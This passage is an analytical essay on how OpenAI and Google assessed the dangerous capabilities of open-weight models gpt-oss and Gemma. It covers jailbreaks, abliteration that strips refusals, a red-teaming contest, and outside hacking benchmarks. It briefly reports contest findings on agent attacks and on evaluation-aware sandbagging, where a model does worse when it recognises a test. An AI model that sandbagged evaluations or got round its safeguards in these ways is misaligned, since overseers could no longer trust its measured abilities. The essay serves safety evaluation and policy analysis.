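The heuristic stops working when the stronger hosted model is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 on some test and the hosted model scores 90. A weaker model could score 80 or 10, and only testing it would show which. If the hosted model scores 48, the conclusion that the weaker model is below the threshold formally holds, but a small error in the test or slightly better prompting could reverse it.

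The second premise can also fail, since a model that is weaker overall may be stronger at one task. In Google's own results, Gemma 2 solved more InterCode challenges than Gemini 1.0 Ultra (34 against 28) and completed more self-proliferation steps (22 against 16), even though Ultra was the largest model in the first Gemini generation. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than Gemma 2 on both, so it would have been a sound comparison. For Gemma 3, Google did not name the more capable model it had in mind.

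Because Gemma's weights are open, an attacker can also retrain it for the dangerous task. The heuristic covers the retrained version only if the stronger model is still more capable. OpenAI's experience suggests that this training might not add much to hacking ability, but Google has not published a measurement of its effect on Gemma.

Google applied the heuristic more carefully to one of its hosted models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) concludes that the model was unlikely to reach any CCL, based on results for the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro. But because earlier Gemini 3 models had come close enough to the cybersecurity level to trigger a warning, Google ran additional hacking tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

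### How close Gemini came to the critical levels

Google sets an alert threshold below each CCL, as an early warning that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the threshold, Google examines it more closely. Google may then add safeguards, or move the threshold if it judges the model still far from the CCL.

Several Gemini models in the table below reached an alert threshold, but none was ultimately judged to have reached a CCL. The results come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), and from the Gemini 3.5 Flash card.

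| Model | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | No alert reported | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Alert threshold reached; Google at first could not rule out the CCL, then decided the model was below it | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Alert threshold not reached | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
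| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | CCL judged unlikely from Gemini 3.1 Pro's results | CCL not reached after extra tests |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |

Google also has CCLs for manipulating people and for automating or accelerating AI research. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed below the alert thresholds for all of these.

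In cybersecurity, how far Gemini 3 Pro fell below the CCL depends on the test. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that cover single steps of an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 10 to 200 attempts succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro then completed none of 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks. Google relied heavily on that second result in judging that the model was below the CCL.

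The weapons results are harder to interpret because Google changed its method between models. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Deep Think on some biology benchmarks but stayed below the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. Google DeepMind said its revised framework was better calibrated to real-world harm and assessed expected harm more directly, rather than mainly measuring ability. The revision may well be an improvement, but it means a stronger model's official status can change while its abilities stay the same or grow, so that status is a weak basis for conclusions about Gemma.

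By August 2026 the margin had narrowed again. Gemini 3.7 Flash is one of Google's cheaper, faster models, yet some experts got accurate, usable information from it for every stage of both weapons scenarios Google tested. Google DeepMind still ruled out the CCL "with reasonable confidence" because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model to get certain details.

### What the Gemini results imply for Gemma 4

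Gemini 3 Pro's results were already public when Google launched Gemma 4. The weapons results are reassuring, because Gemini 3 Pro is the stronger model and had not reached even the alert threshold. The hacking results are less reassuring, because Gemini 3 Pro had passed the alert threshold and Google was relying on its failure to complete any attack from start to finish.

Gemma 4 was still probably well below that level. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge in many subjects, the largest Gemma 4 model scored 19.5% without tools, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4%. The gap was much smaller on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, where Gemma 4 scored 76.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.5%. The gap varies by task, and Google has not published it for hacking.

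Google published less evidence about Gemma 4 than about Gemini 3.5 Flash, even though the safeguards around its hosted models do not cover downloaded copies of Gemma 4. Google could fairly argue that Gemini 3.5 Flash needed extra hacking tests because it was nearly as capable as Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas Gemma 4 was not. But if Google had misjudged Gemini 3.5 Flash, it could have relied on those safeguards.

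Outsiders can check Google's heuristic only if the stronger model's results are public, and they have not always been. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, a few weeks after Gemma 3, without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that critics called this a breach of commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit.

### How Google's evidence differs from OpenAI's

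OpenAI published detailed scores for a version of gpt-oss that it had fine-tuned for harm. Google published ability scores for the standard instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, a one-word verdict on Gemma 3's knowledge of weapons, and no dangerous-capability results for Gemma 4. The Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 reports describe no tests of a model fine-tuned for harm. OpenAI also relied on a hosted model, o3, but it ran both models on the same tests, so readers could see how close their scores were.

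Google has defended its lighter testing on two grounds: Gemma is less capable than models it has tested thoroughly, and larger open models already exist. The first argument is weaker than Gemma's small size makes it seem. The largest Gemma 4 has about a quarter as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, but a chart on Google's product page shows it with an Arena score of 1451, against 1354 for gpt-oss-120b. Arena scores don't measure dangerous ability, but OpenAI thought a model that people rated lower than Gemma 4 deserved a worst-case test.

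The second argument was stronger for Gemma 4 than for Gemma 3, although Google left it out of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. The report includes Arena rankings from June 2026 in which seven open-weight entries ranked above the largest Gemma 4, and the smallest of the seven had 744 billion parameters. Attackers who wanted the most capable open model had better choices than Gemma. But a compressed copy of the largest Gemma 4 takes up about 19 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card, while the models ranked above it need expensive servers. An attacker can rent such servers, so the difference matters mainly to people who want to work privately on their own machine, a group Google's argument doesn't address.

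None of this is evidence that Gemma 4 is dangerous. Judging from what Google has published about Gemini, Gemma 4 was probably below the CCLs at release, and Google may hold private results that would settle the question. But it has not published scores for Gemma 4's weapons knowledge or hacking ability, even for the unmodified model, so outsiders have no official baseline for judging what a modified copy can do.

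## How quickly were the refusals removed, and does that matter?

Copies of gpt-oss and Gemma that rarely refuse appeared within days of each release. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, and a public jailbreak was circulating within a day. By 6 August somebody had altered the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open models. On 7 August another user uploaded a second copy built on the first. PromptLayer, whose catalogue repeats Hugging Face's data, lists 37,000 downloads of the first copy and 52,000 of the second. Less than two weeks after the release, VentureBeat reported that Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, had published a reworked gpt-oss-20b that no longer reasons step by step and answers more freely.

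All three copies start from gpt-oss-20b, which is less capable than the 120b model that OpenAI used for its worst-case tests.

Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, and the hosting company Featherless (2025) dates an uncensored copy of the 27-billion-parameter version to 16 March. Gemma 4 came out on 2 April 2026, and Featherless (2026) lists an uncensored copy of the 26-billion-parameter version from 7 April. According to the listing, that copy refused 11 of 100 test prompts, while Google's original refused all 100. Earlier copies may well exist, since such catalogues include only some of what people upload.

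People get past refusals with a prompt, with further training, or by editing the weights directly, which practitioners call abliteration. A jailbreak prompt doesn't change the model, so each user has to find one that works, but one person can retrain or edit the model and share the new file with everybody else. Whether people can download a modified version therefore matters more than how quickly it was made. An attacker who wants a version of gpt-oss that doesn't refuse doesn't need the skill to make one, because somebody already has.

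### Strong refusals did not help

OpenAI's refusal training seems to have worked fairly well against prompts, even though an altered copy of gpt-oss was online the day after release. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, spent about 15 hours trying to jailbreak gpt-oss-20b and called it "exceptionally robust" against attacks that use only prompts. They also noted that some users resented how cautious the models were.

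Alice, an AI security company, tested this more systematically. It removed the refusals from six models and gave the originals and the altered copies 110 dangerous prompts (Orr, 2026, *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*). The originals consistently refused, while the altered copies answered between 96% and 100% of the prompts. Nvidia's Nemotron went from refusing everything to answering everything. Alice found no sign that stronger refusal training made a model harder to alter. The company sells protection against such risks, so it has an interest in alarming results, but Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of technology, found much the same. In its test of 27 models, the two altered ones complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests (*Guardrails Under Test*).

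Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases from several developers, including Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, and found that whether the newer models were harder to alter depended on the models and the method.

Refusal counts can also mislead, because many come from software that looks for typical refusal phrases, and a model can avoid those phrases while giving a useless answer. Young found that such counts agreed with a better automatic judge on average, but differed from it by about 7 percentage points for a typical model. That difference is too small to explain the 89-point drop reported for Gemma 4.

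### What OpenAI's contest found

On the day it released gpt-oss, OpenAI opened a red-teaming contest, in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses. The contest covered only gpt-oss-20b and ran on Kaggle, a data science competition site, with a $500,000 prize fund. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI asked for new vulnerabilities and harmful behaviours, such as deception and reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored).

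More than 5,900 people took part in OpenAI's red-teaming challenge, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from MCML, a Munich research centre. MCML's own team placed in the top 20 with an entry on weaknesses in safeguards that depend on the model reasoning about its rules. A participant, ndurner, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that there were over 600 submissions and that fifteen teams presented their work at the end. One of those teams had found that gpt-oss-20b could mistake invented rules for its own, as could OpenAI's o4-mini.

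Holistic AI (2025), which won one of the ten top awards with University College London, tested the model as an agent, meaning a system that uses tools and passes tasks between copies of itself. One kind of attack succeeded 67% of the time against the agent and never against the model alone. The figure comes from a press release by Holistic AI, which sells software for overseeing such systems. Still, the result suggests that a refusal rate measured in a chat window may not hold once someone connects the model to other software.

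Nearly all of these findings concern what the model is willing to do, because OpenAI had asked for flaws and misbehaviour. OpenAI didn't ask entrants to show that gpt-oss-20b could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and nobody won a prize for doing so. The contest therefore isn't evidence for or against the claim that gpt-oss is below High capability.

One finding bears indirectly on that claim. The jury in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* praised ndurner's work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model performs worse when it appears to recognise a test. If gpt-oss did this on tests of dangerous ability, its scores would understate that ability. The worst-case version of gpt-oss-120b is probably less exposed to the problem, because OpenAI trained it with rewards for succeeding on similar tasks, which should discourage deliberate failure. Google has not published its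 tests of Gemma, so outsiders cannot check whether they offer similar reassurance.

### How many uncensored copies exist

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counted 8,164 copies that other users had repackaged, mostly by compressing them to run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs traced 57% of the total to Western models, and 17% of those to Gemma, so roughly one altered model in ten descends from Gemma.

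These numbers are approximate. 10a Labs searched only Hugging Face, by keyword, so it missed private copies and models published elsewhere. It had GPT-5 sort the results and did not check a sample by hand. It counted repositories, the folders in which people publish models, so two entries may hold the same weights.

The number of uncensored models has grown quickly, largely because of automation. Producers made about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before a popular automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

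Downloads are harder to interpret. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 and found that they averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A few very popular models probably account for much of that. A person or automated system can download the same model many times, so the total doesn't show how many people use these models, let alone how many use them for harm.

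Hugging Face could take the copies down, but this would have limited effect. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. More than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or similar were on the site in July 2026, and many were still there in November. 10a Labs found that other users repackage each original 2.4 times on average, often under separate accounts and on other sites, so deleting the original leaves the copies in place. One of the biggest repackagers, responsible for 936 copies, is no longer on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that account's copies still exist elsewhere.

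Three accounts made 52% of all the repackaged copies, so acting against a few accounts would make uncensored models harder to find. That might deter casual users, but it would do little to stop someone who already has the file.

### How much ability the copies keep

Removing refusals matters more because it mostly leaves the model's abilities intact. OpenAI's researchers removed nearly all refusals from gpt-oss without lowering its score on graduate-level science questions. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested Gemma 3 on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 71.2% before the removal and 71.3% after it. The 27-billion-parameter model went from 76.4% to 76.2%, a difference of two questions. Across 42 altered models, Young found average changes in ability ranging from a loss of 4.2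 points to a gain of 0.9.

Multiple-choice questions are short, and damage from the edits could show up more in long tasks. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that the edits often degrade the very largest models. But an attacker can try several published copies and keep the best one, so it is safer to assume that a good uncensored Gemma is about as capable as the original.

A model with its refusals removed isn't quite the same model, though. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and altered versions of Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen on a task where they bet on whether a market would rise. The altered Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often. The edit also made Gemma less confident in its answers and Qwen more confident. None of the versions showed any real skill at the task. The edit changed the models' judgement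 without making them better or worse at following instructions, which weakens the case for treating a test of the original as a test of every copy.

Removing refusals doesn't add much ability either. Young cites an experiment in which the edit raised the share of unsafe requests that a model answered from 10% to 47%, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another experiment, altered coding models agreed to plant security flaws in software, but their success rate depended on their size.

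### What this means for OpenAI's claim

OpenAI expected people to remove the refusals, and each uncensored copy of gpt-oss is a weaker form of a model OpenAI had already built and tested. These copies do not refute the claim that gpt-oss stayed below dangerous capability thresholds, no matter how many are published.

Only a copy whose abilities someone had raised to High capability would do that. There are signs that people try this. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review that the British government commissioned, refers to numerous open-weight models that people have fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. 10a Labs found 178 malicious datasets alongside the uncensored models. But neither source measured whether the resulting models were any better at those tasks than OpenAI's worst-case version, so the counts show only how widely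 a given level of ability has spread.

Altered copies of gpt-oss with the refusals removed were available about a day after its release, so the public cannot rely on those refusals for safety. OpenAI spent considerable effort on them, and a reader of its launch material could easily have thought they were the main protection.

Refusals still do some good. A business that builds a customer service tool on the standard gpt-oss doesn't want it to explain how to make explosives, and most people who use such a tool can't swap the model for another. Someone acting on impulse might also give up after a refusal. But even in these cases, refusals are only a partial barrier. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found that unmodified open-weight models complied with 19.2% of the unsafe requests it tested. 10a Labs puts the figure for the modified models in that study at 74.1%.

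### What it means for Gemma

The consequences are worse for Google's evidence, because so much of what Google has published about Gemma 4 concerns refusals. Within that limit, the evidence looks sound. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search for prompts that draw harmful answers from the released models. The search succeeded 12.3% of the time against Gemma 4, 21.3 points lower than against Gemma 3. Its success rate against Gemma 3 was 14.7 points higher than against Gemma 2, possibly because Google had rebuilt the model to handle images. The exact rates are uncertain because the two automatic judges agreed only weakly on which answers were harmful, but the pattern held in every repeat of the experiment.

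So Google's claim of a large improvement over Gemma 3 has some outside support. But an uncensored copy of Gemma 4 was available five days after the release. The 12.3% violation rate is very weak evidence of how that copy behaves, and a person who wants harmful help will use it instead of the version that was tested.

The argument that Gemma poses little extreme risk in the hands of a determined user therefore depends entirely on its dangerous capabilities being low, and Google has published no scores for those capabilities in Gemma 4.

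### One safeguard, and no way to repair it

The most serious objection to both releases holds even if everything OpenAI said about refusals is true. If people can remove refusals within days, the only safeguard left is the estimate of the model's ability, and neither company can do anything if that estimate turns out to be wrong. If the ability of gpt-oss or Gemma was underestimated, thousands of uncensored copies would remain in circulation, and because of the repackaging that 10a Labs describes, not even Hugging Face could remove them all. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals is already working to keep it available in case platforms like Hugging Face take abliterated models down, according to the NPR story that Michigan Public carried.

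*Guardrails Under Test* makes a version of this argument about terrorism. It argues that a model's ability limits how much help it could give, while its guardrails determine how much of that help users get, so removing the guardrails makes all of it available. The article calls the release of open-weight models "potentially catastrophically irreversible" for that reason, though it does not oppose publishing weights. It recommends that developers test how well refusals withstand attempts to remove them before releasing a model, and look for ways to build refusal in so deeply that removing it would ruin the model. According to the article, no open-weight developer has publicly shown a convincing way to do that.

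Filtering dangerous material out of the training data might provide a second safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update cites evidence that filtering is more robust than other protections, but calls the available techniques immature overall. For gpt-oss, at least, the filter seems to have added little safety.

None of this shows that either estimate was wrong. But the margin for error looks fairly thin for gpt-oss in biology, where the case depended heavily on a comparison with o3. Outsiders can't tell how wide the margin is for Gemma 4.

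### The reply from marginal risk

OpenAI argues that an error would matter less than this suggests, because attackers can choose other open models that did nearly as well in most of its biology tests. People remove the refusals from those models too, so someone looking for an uncensored model in August 2025 would have found many even without gpt-oss. In the 10a Labs count, Meta's Llama accounts for about half of the Western-derived uncensored models, and Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese-derived ones.

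The reply has become stronger for gpt-oss over time. In July 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. An attacker with the money to run a model of that size has little reason to prefer gpt-oss. Newer open models have probably made any mistakes OpenAI made in 2025 less important.

Some defenders of uncensored models argue more broadly that the information is on the internet anyway. The toolmaker NPR interviewed compared AI to a search engine. *Guardrails Under Test* replies that a model can gather scattered facts, add missing detail and encourage someone through a long conversation, and that small amounts of help add up. That is a good answer to the search engine comparison, but it doesn't answer OpenAI's version of the argument, because an uncensored Qwen can do the same things.

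OpenAI's version has a different weakness because it depends on the alternatives being about as good at the dangerous task and about as easy to use. For gpt-oss, the first condition mostly held, except in finding errors in laboratory protocols, where it beat all three rivals. For Gemma 4, the second condition is the problem, because the open models that ranked above it are too large to run on a single home graphics card. The relevant comparison is with other models that fit on the same card, but Google has not published one for any dangerous task.

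## What have outside tests found about hacking ability?

Few outsiders have tested how well gpt-oss can hack, and hardly any have tested Gemma. The most useful scores come from the US government, which tested gpt-oss in 2025 mainly as a comparison for Chinese models. It scored higher than most other open models of the time, but far below the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

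### What the US government measured

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The Trump administration had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the results as evidence that "American AI dominates". CAISI therefore had no obvious reason to understate how well an American model could hack.

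In December 2025, CAISI compared gpt-oss's hacking scores with those of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model that Moonshot released the month before. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications, and Cybench is a public set of capture-the-flag hacking challenges. The figures are the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
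| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

gpt-oss did better than all three DeepSeek models on both tests. On Cybench it also beat Kimi K2 Thinking, which was three months newer, and came out slightly ahead of Opus 4, a hosted model.

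OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss would not significantly advance open models was about biology. The model may well have advanced them in hacking, since it scored 14 points higher on Cybench than DeepSeek R1-0528, one of the three open models OpenAI had compared it with in biology. Kimi K2 Thinking later overtook gpt-oss on CVE-Bench, but a month after release it had less than 5% of the downloads that gpt-oss had at the same age.

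CAISI also tested whether a common jailbreak would get the models to answer overtly malicious requests. DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the US reference models with 8%. CAISI's summary gives no separate rate for gpt-oss. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports rates of 5 to 12% for the US models.

The jailbreak result is not evidence about whether a model reached a dangerous capability threshold, because it measures whether the model complies with harmful requests, not how capable it is. In CAISI's results, for example, R1-0528 was much easier to jailbreak than the American models but worse at hacking than gpt-oss.

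The hacking scores are only partial evidence about OpenAI's High threshold. One way to reach that threshold is to automate finding and exploiting flaws. CVE-Bench tests something similar, but only on web applications, and gpt-oss failed more than half of it. CTF challenges are easier than live networks in at least one important way, because someone has planted a solution. CAISI also tested the standard model, but this is less of a problem for hacking than it would be for biology, because OpenAI's fine-tuning had hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking.

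### OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity

After a sharp rise in its models' CTF scores in late 2025, OpenAI warned that upcoming models might reach High capability in cybersecurity, Infosecurity Magazine reported. On 5 February 2026, six months after publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first model that "hits 'high'" in cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is more cautious, stating that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

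GPT-5.3-Codex is a useful reference point because OpenAI applied the same definition of High to it as to gpt-oss. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each one took three skills: finding advanced exploits (which it tests with professional CTF challenges), carrying an attack through from start to finish (cyber ranges), and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection (CVE-Bench). It considers strong results on all three tests necessary for High but not sufficient. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all of them.

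gpt-oss solved 42.2% of the CVE-Bench challenges in CAISI's tests. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.2-Codex solved 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 90%. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough to reach its High threshold, so the pass mark may lie between 87% and 90%. CAISI's set-up may have differed from OpenAI's, which used only 34 of the 40 challenges and gave the models neither the source code nor a description of the flaw.

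GPT-5 allows a fairer comparison because CAISI tested it alongside gpt-oss. It scored 23 points higher than gpt-oss on CVE-Bench and 24 points higher on Cybench. OpenAI did not treat GPT-5, or the later and stronger GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, as High in cybersecurity. gpt-oss was therefore well behind a model that was still several releases short of the threshold.

Treating a model as High when that level can't be ruled out is a stricter standard than OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, but gpt-oss stays below High in hacking under both. Under the approach OpenAI took in 2026, a model that fails any of the three tests stays below High, and even the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had fine-tuned for harm scored zero on all five cyber ranges without hints. OpenAI's case in biology has no such clear failure to support it.

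This comparison depends on OpenAI's own scale, though. No outsider appears to have checked whether GPT-5.2-Codex belonged below High, and if OpenAI set that threshold too high, gpt-oss is closer to a dangerous level than the comparison suggests. Only OpenAI seems to have published cyber-range results for gpt-oss. Cyber ranges are the tests that come closest to what the High threshold describes, although OpenAI's have no defenders who might notice the attack and contain fewer distractions than a real network.

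### Smaller tests, and the near-absence of Gemma

*PentestEval* (2025) is the other independent benchmark with detailed hacking scores for gpt-oss. It gives two sets of scores for each stage of a penetration test, an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses in a system. gpt-oss-120b did badly at listing a target's weaknesses. Its overlap with the correct list was 0.12 in one set and 0.00 in the other, compared with 0.51 and 0.21 for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. It did much better at revising exploits, scoring 0.69 and 0.90, compared with 0.58 in both sets for GPT-4o.

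The zero for gpt-oss is odd, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, a far older model, scored 0.20 on the same measure. DeepSeek R1 also scored zero, and both models reason at length before answering, so the test may have handled their output badly. On writing exploits that worked, gpt-oss scored 0.00 and 0.43, close to GPT-4o's 0.06 and 0.55. None of these results suggests a model that could run an attack by itself.

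Gemma is nearly absent from the outside evidence. The score tables in CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models include no version of it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) covers 240 challenges from four public sets but tests only six models, all among the strongest available. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports results for more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese developers, but leaves out both Gemma and gpt-oss. Researchers want to know what the best models can do, so models small enough for a home computer, which an attacker can use without anyone watching, get little attention.

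*Beyond Success Rate* shows how far the frontier has moved since CAISI tested gpt-oss. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the harder form of Cybench. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% after refusing about nine in ten. For somebody without special access, an uncensored copy of gpt-oss could be more useful than a far more capable hosted model that refuses.

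The most detailed outside test of Gemma's hacking ability came from the security firm TrustedSec, twelve days after Google released Gemma 4. In *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, McGrath (2026) ran six models on his own server, including the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, and tested them on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop used for security training. Each model had a one-line instruction to act as a penetration tester, a tool for sending web requests, another for encoding text, and between five and ten turns. Every model tried all eight challenges 100 times each.

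Gemma 4 came first, succeeding in 788 of 800 attempts (98.5%). McGrath had expected pass rates of 60 to 70%. But the challenges were simple, some prompts included step-by-step instructions, and all the models had prior knowledge of Juice Shop. In one challenge, nearly every success used a shortcut instead of the intended attack.

The models failed when an attack needed a long chain of steps. McGrath dropped a group of challenges that involved extracting data from a database after Qwen 3.5, which finished second overall, failed all 256 attempts. He concluded that none of the models could keep to a plan over ten or more steps, and partly blamed his bare set-up, which gave them no proper memory. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, solved everything in less than ten minutes.

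McGrath's results suggest that Gemma 4 could help a beginner attack a badly built website if someone had already pointed out where to look. Such an attack would be far less serious than the high-impact attacks in Google's cybersecurity CCL. McGrath's blog post covers only eight exercises, but it is better public evidence of Gemma 4's hacking ability than anything in Google's own report on the model.

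McGrath also planned to include gpt-oss-20b but removed it because it did not call tools reliably. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its own message format, so the fault may have been in the software connecting the model to the tools.

Size may also limit the smaller models' hacking ability. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) tested twelve set-ups of locally run open models on ten tasks, with three attempts at each. In each task the model had to build an input that triggers a known software flaw. No model with fewer than 27 billion parameters solved any of the tasks that separated the stronger set-ups from the weaker ones. If the same limit applies to gpt-oss and Gemma, gpt-oss-20b and every Gemma 4 model except the largest would be unable to solve those tasks.

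### Other open models have moved much further

The fullest public comparison of open and hosted models is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It tested models on 70 tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as analysing a compiled program or attacking a website. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight would normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task.

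GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from four months earlier. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, so a model that anyone can download had matched it on these tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI did not name those models, so gpt-oss may have been one of them.

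GLM-5.2 did less well on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to finishing, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

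CAISI followed the same models over the year and reached similar conclusions. To compare models across many benchmarks, it uses a method from exam marking called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

P(model *i* solves task *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI rates models on a scale where an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. In May 2026, it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260, averaged over cybersecurity and four other fields. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On difficult CTF challenges, it estimated V4 Pro's score at 32%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

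CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with AISI that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the same CTF set. On ExploitBench, where models try to turn 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, it scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused an ExploitBench task.

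Moonshot's Kimi K3 went further within weeks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers the two institutes' joint tests, reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same comparison. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

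On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks autonomously if directed and given initial access. The simulated network has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alerts, and a path deliberately built in for the attacker. Even so, gpt-oss had managed nothing comparable in OpenAI's tests a year earlier.

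### Could better tools lift gpt-oss or Gemma?

The models above are new, whereas any improvement in gpt-oss's hacking since August 2025 must have come from further training or better scaffolding. Scaffolding looks more promising, since OpenAI's fine-tuned model failed largely because it managed its tools and time badly.

Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, tested how much scaffolding can help models with privilege escalation, in which an attacker with a limited account on a computer tries to take full control of it. They identified six common ways in which the models failed and tried five remedies, including summarising the history so far, looking up reference material and prompting the model to reflect on its last result, which helped most. With guidance, these remedies raised the success rate of two small models,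 Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, from 8% to 67%, matching GPT-4o with the same help.

The remedies Probst and colleagues tried fairly directly address the failures OpenAI saw in gpt-oss, so a similar gain seems possible. But privilege escalation is only one step in an attack, and the small models still struggled most with finding the weakness. They also started from a very low base, and gpt-oss might gain less because OpenAI had already trained it to use tools.

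*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* found a different bottleneck. In almost every run, the model correctly named the vulnerable function and the missing check. Runs failed because the model could not build the exact input needed or did not learn from a rejected attempt. A scaffold that tests each input and feeds back the result might help, though the models in that study already had some feedback.

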